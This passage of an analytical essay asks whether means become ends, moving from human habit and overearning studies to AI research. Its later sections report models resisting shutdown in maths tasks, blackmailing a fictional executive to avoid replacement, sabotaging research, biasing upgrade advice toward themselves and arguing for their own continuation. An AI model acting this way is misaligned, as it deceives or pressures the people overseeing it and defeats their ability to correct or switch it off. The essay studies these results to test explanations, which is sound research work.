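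These are anecdotes, and other explanations are possible. The sailor may miss the company of the crew, which he might have wanted for its own sake all along. Finding him equally good company on land would test this. But even if Allport was right about all four people, only the miser's new end resembles a convergent instrumental drive. The other three wanted the sea, music and good workmanship, which are useful for far fewer goals than money is. Allport's examples therefore support the idea that a person's means can become ends, but give little reason to expect those ends to be the drives.

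### Rats, levers and snacks

Psychologists have tested whether repeating an action is enough to make it independent of the goal it first served. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reports two experiments on hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. While the rats were away from the lever, the researchers paired one of the foods with an injection that made the animals ill, which gave them an aversion to it. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than those with an aversion to the free food.

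The lever delivered no food during this last stage, so the rats couldn't learn from new pellets that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. These rats therefore pressed the lever as a means of getting food.

Later experiments by Dickinson and his colleagues found that after much longer training, rats go on pressing for food they no longer want. This became the standard evidence that repetition turns a purposeful action into a habit. But rats don't always develop such habits. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats after a fixed or random number of presses, and the rats' pressing appeared to become more goal-directed over time.

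Even when a rat keeps pressing the lever, the usual explanation is that the cage and the lever trigger the pressing automatically, not that the rat has come to want to press. If the rat wanted to press for the sake of pressing, it should be willing to work to reach a lever.

People seem to be harder to train into habits than rats. In the first apparent success, by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues in 2009, 31 people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos. They practised for one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Afterwards, those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had practised for three days kept pressing for it.

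*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five later experiments that failed to produce the same effect. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Those with more practice were no more likely to keep protecting that wrist.

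Two of the five experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In New York, 64 people practised and then ate one snack until they wanted no more. The researchers then measured how much each person's pressing rate had changed between training and a three-minute test without rewards.

| Practice | Average presses in training | Change for the snack still wanted | Change for the other snack |
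|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 per second | −0.24 per second |
| 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 per second | −0.40 per second |

If the longer practice had created a habit, the three-day group would have distinguished less between the snacks. But the gap between the two changes was slightly larger after three days (0.84 presses per second) than after one (0.66), and that difference could easily be due to chance. The other repetition, with 51 people in Amsterdam, didn't produce the effect either.

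Two more teams failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they were full of after only one day of practice, so the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. Others might have been bored, or might have thought that the researchers wanted them to earn as much as possible.

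The team therefore used money instead of food, and devalued one of the two rewards by making it a loss. Most of the 107 students in the analysis adjusted their behaviour, and three days of practice had no more effect than one. Students who had misunderstood the change were more likely to appear to act from habit. The researchers also reanalysed the two other teams' data and found that apparent habits there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

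Researchers can also test for habits by changing the rules so that pressing prevents the reward. This test also failed to reveal habits in people, according to Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people report that their responses felt more automatic, but it didn't make those responses harder to change. Perhaps a measurable effect would require weeks or months of practice.

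Habits do appear when people have to respond very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that people who fall back on a practised response under time pressure choose the response that serves their goal when they have longer to prepare. So repetition can form a habit while the original goal remains and usually overrides it. This is fairly strong evidence that a few days of repetition don't turn a means into an end, but not strong evidence about what forty years of earning money might do.

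### Earning more than anyone can use

Money is difficult to devalue, because even someone with no immediate use for it can save it for retirement, emergencies or heirs. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues removed these reasons to save in the experiments they published as "Overearning" (2013). Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how participants listened to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. One group got a chocolate for every 20 presses and the other for every 120. Afterwards they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

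The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. They therefore listened to about 128 bursts of noise for chocolates they left behind. HuffPost reports that they predicted they would eat only 3.75, so they kept earning well past the amount they expected to eat. The low earners earned 2.5 on average, and both groups spent about the same amount of time listening to the noise.

Two further experiments suggest that the high earners had not come to want chocolates regardless of whether they could eat them. In the first, participants earned jokes, all of which then appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to enjoy them. The best number was 6.6 on average. Participants earned 11.3 if they started straight away, but only 6.9 if the researchers first asked them to think about how many they wanted to earn. Those who thought first were also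 significantly happier. If participants had wanted a large number of jokes for its own sake, thinking first should not have reduced their earnings by 39%.

Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a second experiment with chocolates, in which some participants learned on reaching 12 that they could earn no more, although they could go on listening to the noise. They chose less noise and more music than participants without a limit, so they didn't want the work for its own sake. They also rated themselves as happier. People who wanted ever more chocolates would probably have resented the limit.

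Hsee and his colleagues call this behaviour "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. They still wanted to enjoy the rewards, and thinking about the rewards changed what they did. But this goal had little influence on them while they were earning, so they earned too much without acquiring a new final goal.

Hsee doesn't claim that these results apply directly to working life, though he thinks they might. Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell by less than 10%. Mindless accumulation is one possible explanation, but many people also wanted bigger houses, better medical care or more security.

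### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley asked why money motivates people so strongly when no other animal uses it. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. Their review compares two explanations. In the Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can get with it. In the Drug Theory, money can also act on a motive that evolved for something else, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing the energy of sugar. They call such a thing a "functionless motivator".

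They conclude that the Tool Theory can't explain everything people do with money, and that adding the Drug Theory explains the rest. They suggest that money exploits people's instincts for trading and for playing with objects. But they admit that both theories are metaphors, and that the failure of one isn't evidence that the other is satisfactory.

Some of Lea and Webley's evidence is weaker than it looks. In one brain-imaging study, immediate monetary rewards activated areas associated with immediate reward, although the money came as tokens for an online bookshop whose books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, the brain should respond to it as a delayed reward. But an agent that wants the contents of a chest also has reason to respond as soon as it gets the key, because its expected future reward has risen. An immediate response to money could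 therefore reflect its value as a means.

Lea and Webley also discuss the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought money's power comes from its association with many different rewards. A hungry rat may stop working for food once it is full, but money keeps its appeal when any one need is satisfied. Lea and Webley classify this as a Drug Theory because Skinner explained money's appeal by association, not by an understanding of what it can buy. However, a pure tool with many uses would keep its appeal in the same way, so money's lasting appeal isn't evidence that people want it for its own sake.

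In the commentary *What good are facts?*, Ainslie (2006) considers it clear that money has an emotional value beyond its usefulness for getting goods. By contrast, the commentary *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) argues that the distinction between tools and drugs is too vague to reveal much about money, and that it applies just as ambiguously to food and sex. It also finds that problem gamblers' motivation is literally like that of drug addicts.

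Even if the Drug Theory is right, it describes a different process from the one Allport had in mind. His sailor came to love the sea because he had gone there to earn a living. A person who enjoys money because it satisfies an instinct for trading or play already had that instinct, and money gave it a new object. Either process may lead people to want money they don't need, but when money satisfies an existing instinct, it hasn't become an end through its usefulness. Lea and Webley also present the Drug Theory as a supplement to the Tool Theory, so in their view people still want money for what it buys, as well as for any other appeal it has.

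### When an organisation outlives its purpose

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the displacement of goals. An organisation makes rules as a means to serve the public reliably, and trains its officials to follow them strictly. Over time, the officials may come to treat following the rules as the purpose of their work. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

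His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The American authorities refused Balchen citizenship because he hadn't lived in the United States continuously for five years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. The residence rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had a lasting connection with the country, which Balchen clearly had.

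But the officials who turned him down need not have cared about the rule for its own sake. Merton pointed out that bureaucratic careers, with their steady promotions and pensions, reward people for discipline. An official may follow a foolish rule to protect a pension, in which case the rule is still a means, but to the official's end rather than the public's. An organisation can therefore lose sight of its purpose without any of its members turning a means into an end.

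The same is true of the pattern social scientists call Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. When people use a measure as a target, it becomes a worse measure of what they care about. Heylighen's examples are teachers who focus on raising exam scores instead of understanding, and scientists who publish many fragmentary papers because universities count publications. Some of them may have come to value high scores or long publication lists for their own sake. To find out, a university could stop counting publications and see whether its scientists go back to writing fewer and better papers.

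The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis went through something close to a devaluation test. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and a large network of volunteers raised money for it in a campaign called the March of Dimes. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. With its purpose largely achieved, the foundation turned in 1958 to other diseases, particularly birth defects, instead of closing, and it still exists as March of Dimes. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), used it as an example of an organisation that replaces an achieved goal with a new one.

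The foundation appears to have come to value its own survival, and some of its staff presumably wanted to keep their jobs. But its volunteers and donors may always have wanted to protect children from disease, with polio as the most urgent case. If so, they still had that goal, just as the shopper in Yudkowsky's story still wanted chocolate after the earthquake, and they had good reason to keep a working network of fundraisers together. Survival would look more like a final goal if there were evidence that the foundation would have refused to hand its work over to a better-run charity.

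The foundation's actions before 1955 are more informative. An organisation whose only goal was to survive would have had a reason not to end the disease that brought in its donations. It could have spent all the money on treatment, which patients would have needed every year. The foundation did pay for treatment, but it also financed the vaccine that made its original purpose largely obsolete.

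## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can test an AI system more thoroughly than anyone could test the polio foundation. They can run the same situation a thousand times, change one condition and compare the results, and sometimes they also control the training. When a trained system pursues a means such as survival, it may be doing so only to serve its task, or training may have turned the means into an end, as Turner feared. If the system learned from human writing, it may also be imitating people, or machines in stories, that want to stay alive. Imitation can overlap with the other two explanations because it concerns where a behaviour comes from. For example, a system could imitate a character who wants to survive in order to complete a mission.

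### Spare keys and shields

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a maze game. The agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. They then put the agent, without further training, into mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

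Half of the keys were now useless, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

The agent failed the devaluation test because it kept collecting spare keys, which are as useless as the key to an empty chest. It can't have been imitating people, since the network had learned only from the game and had never seen human text. Because the spare keys didn't serve the task either, the remaining explanation is some kind of learned end, but perhaps not a desire to own keys. An agent that wanted keys would have no reason to chase the ones it already had, so this one may have been responding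 to the sight of a key, more like the rats that press a lever out of habit.

Another game in the same paper shows how hard it is to identify such an agent's goal. In the training levels, a coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Like many game-playing agents, this one had a part that chose its actions and a part that estimated the value of each situation. When the researchers made the wall passable, the value-estimating part rated touching the wall highest, but the action-choosing part ran through it all 114 times the agent got there. Neither part was pursuing the coin, and they had apparently learned different substitutes for it.

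Keys are useful only in that game. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), studies a means that is closer to one of the drives. Its agents collect apples while monsters attack them, and they can pick up shields for protection. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. In long games, agents that had trained only on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents that had trained on 200-step games. The 25-step games ended before the agents could learn what to do once the monsters were gone. Agents that trained on 100-step games did experience the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

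These results support the earlier point that training corrects a liking for a means only where the liking lowers the score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this point to a rebuilt version of keys and chests, using an imaginary agent that gets a reward for keys as well as chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, this agent would fetch keys a little too early but still go on to open chests, so it would behave almost the same as an agent that wants only chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys and open the chests late.

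In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much better when the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels. So even a few training tasks that penalize waste might weaken an agent's preference for spare money or computing power.

### Returning to the original goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran something like a devaluation test on language models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but told it to pursue profit for a while to help achieve that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion, the model no longer needed more profit and was supposed to go back to reducing emissions.

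The researchers made sure each model finished the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks. Over the next ten simulated quarters, they measured whether it bought low-emission stocks and sold the others. They compared these choices with those from a run in which the same model had pursued low emissions from the start. For example, a model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after the profit phase would get a drift score of 0.2.

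All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

After the longer profit phases, the models were probably following the precedent of their earlier trades, not acquiring a lasting desire for profit. Their networks didn't change during the simulation, so the effect differs from the habits that long training sometimes creates in rats. Only the text each model had to read before its next decision grew, including the record of its own trades. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue patterns in that text.

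A further experiment gives some evidence against a general liking for money. The models had a single goal from the start, then received simulated emails and news articles pushing them toward a different one. With simple instructions, models told to reduce emissions had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37, while models told to maximize profit drifted further, scoring 0.51 to 0.93. If the models had wanted money for its own sake, they should have drifted less when profit was their goal.

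*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar simulation with more recent models. The models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A model that had just taken over couldn't have come to value the weaker agent's trades by making them, so pattern-following is a much more likely explanation than a learned final goal. An agent that gathers too many resources could still pass that behaviour on to its successors.

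### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, reported that some language models interfered with being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, describes tests of thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

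Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The team used a stricter measure that also counted the model as noncompliant if it first tried to save its answers. The noncompliance rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable, but both sets of rates fall sharply as the instructions become clearer.

| Condition | Grok 4 resisted | Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once |
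|---|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 88–95% | 93% |
| Instructions ask the model to allow shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| They add that shutdown matters even if it interrupts the task | 67% | – |
| They put shutdown above every other instruction | 2% | 0% |
| They also warn that a newer model will replace this one | – | 0% |
| The notice arrives only after the model submits its answers | – | 0% |

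The last condition comes closest to a devaluation test. Once the model has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps it solve the maths problems, but a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have as much reason to resist. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. This is good evidence that these models had resisted mainly to finish the task.

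Gemini's written reasoning is consistent with this. In the runs where it was told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also expressed suspicion that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, according to another copy of Gemini that the researchers used to classify the reasoning.

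A Palisade researcher agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said Palisade had never claimed the models had a general desire to survive. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably clear instructions remove the resistance. They eliminated it in the DeepMind tests, but Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also points out that the Palisade study used only one task, in which nothing harmful depended on the shutdown.

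These results don't rule out a weak desire to survive that instructions override. As with spare computers, researchers could test for this desire by checking whether a model with nothing left to do would give up part of its score on another task to keep running.

An agent can be hard to switch off without having a lasting desire to survive. If it works out anew in each task that it can't finish while it is off, it will resist every time, even though its final goal differs from task to task. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to switch the agent off, but it doesn't support the motivational reading.

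Training may still have given the models a new end. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems could be part of the cause. Such training rewards solving problems, so it could teach a model to finish a task even after the person who set it wants the model to stop. The new end would then be finishing tasks, which isn't one of the drives, and survival would still be a means. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

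### Threatened with replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested sixteen models. In its best-known experiment, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that an executive was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to The Next Web (2026), GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 79% of the time.

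The researchers varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. The Jerusalem Post names both among the triggers for harmful behaviour. In the most relevant version, the model had no explicit goal, and the emails stated that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

The blackmail is harder to explain as a means of completing a task than the shutdown results are, because it continued when the model and its replacement had the same priorities. As Bostrom noted, an agent has little reason to preserve itself if a copy will pursue its goal. A replacement with the same goal should do almost as well, so giving the two models the same priorities removed most of the instrumental value of survival.

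Some models gave reasons why self-preservation would still serve their goals, such as doubting that the replacement really had the same priorities. Others simply claimed that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this was due to a real desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, but suspected a combination.

The models might also have been playing a part, since a story with a secret affair and a 5 p.m. deadline strongly suggests blackmail. But The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. This is some evidence against deliberate play-acting, although a character in a thriller would also believe that its situation was real. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that Anthropic hasn't observed such blackmail outside experiments.

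Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a much less dramatic scenario. They gave each model the same decision about a software upgrade twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. For example, the system in use might average 80% on some standard tests and the replacement 82%. If a model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, and switching when it is the new one, its recommendation depends on its role.

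The researchers tested 23 models on 1,000 such scenarios. The share of scenarios in which a model reversed its advice in this way ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning. It exceeded 40% for 13 of the models. Biased models' answers often included invented switching costs when the model was the old system, but dismissed the same costs when it was the new one. Most of the bias appeared when the two systems had almost the same scores.

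This behavior has been called self-preservation, but a model cast as a replacement that nobody has installed yet has no position to preserve. The models seemed to favor whichever system they were assigned to represent, which fits a learned habit of speaking for one's role at least as well as it fits a desire to survive.

The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that the bias is shallow. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at greater length, its rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a rate of 85.6% without extended reasoning and 41.6% with it. An agent normally keeps its final goals when it reflects on them, as the earlier argument about goal preservation predicts. If these models valued survival for its own sake, thinking longer shouldn't have made them seem more willing to be replaced, unless it made them better at hiding the desire to survive.

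### Learning to want survival from people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed in 2026 that language models come to value self-preservation as an end by imitating people. The models first learn to predict text, almost all of it written by people who wanted to stay alive. To predict these people well, a model has to reproduce the effects of that desire, and it may continue to do so when it acts for itself. If so, it would resist being switched off even when it had no task to finish. It would have acquired survival as an end from people, for whom evolution had already made it one, rather than first valuing it as a means during training.

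Anthropic blames fiction and discussion about dangerous machines in the training text for blackmail by its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered two explanations. One was that Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had generalized badly. The other was that its safety training, which then consisted mostly of conversations, hadn't covered situations in which the model uses tools and acts alone. The model would then fall back on what it had learned about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story from the text it was first trained on.

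They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. In a test in which a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name shouldn't matter if the model is only pursuing its task, or if it wants to survive whatever it is called. The difference would make sense if safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and left the model's expectations about other AIs largely unchanged. Misbehaviour also declined during later reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special preparation, which is evidence against the rewards causing it.

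They then tried several ways of changing the behaviour. The first two rows below give the average rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives the rate for blackmail alone, from a different set of experiments.

| Extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | 22% | 3% |
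| Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

Training on conversations in which the model advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the best examples of refusal, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. Neither these conversations nor the stories were about an AI facing blackmail or shutdown.

Stories could improve a model's behavior even if other stories hadn't caused the problem. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by varying how much discussion of AI appeared in the initial training text of fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave notably more, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened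 these effects but didn't remove them.

This is strong evidence that text about AI influences how models behave, though the scores measure misbehaviour in general, not a desire to survive. It also fits Anthropic's explanation better than Russell's, since a desire that models acquire from people in general should depend much less on what they read about machines. To test Russell's claim, researchers could remove nearly all text about AI from a model's training data and see whether the model still resists shutdown when it has nothing left to do.

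A model that learned from stories to resist shutdown may still have learned to treat survival as a means. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that had been told to serve American interests. It reasoned that decommissioning would prevent this, and then decided on blackmail. Omohundro's chess robot would have reasoned the same way about being unplugged, and writers who gave their fictional machines a mission presumably had the same logic in mind. Only Russell's version of the imitation explanation makes survival an end.

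*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on text about what it is can change what it tries to protect. Researchers trained versions of five models on different statements about what they are, none of which mentioned preferences or actions. One version learned that it was its parameters, the numbers that make up a neural network, and would end when they no longer existed. It then declined more often when a maintainer proposed deleting its parameters. Across all versions, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the direction the researchers had predicted.

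The training mostly made the models more willing to accept changes to whatever they hadn't learned to regard as themselves, and didn't make them more resistant to change overall. This supports the earlier point that self-preservation depends on what an agent counts as itself. It also fits imitation fairly well, because the training text didn't link the parameters to any task, and people also try to protect what they think they are. But the models might just have been giving answers consistent with the statements they had learned.

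Training can also directly teach a model to value its own operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on single answers in favour of keeping the model running. The researchers then tested them in 36 conversations of up to eight turns, and a separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Answers in which the model expressed a personal stake in continuing had the strongest effect. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own survival but didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

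The model had learned to argue that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and leave work unfinished, which are reasons to value survival as a means. A model that valued survival for its own sake could give the same reasons, so researchers can't identify the model's motive from its arguments alone. They could save the context, finish the work, and see whether the model still argues against shutdown.
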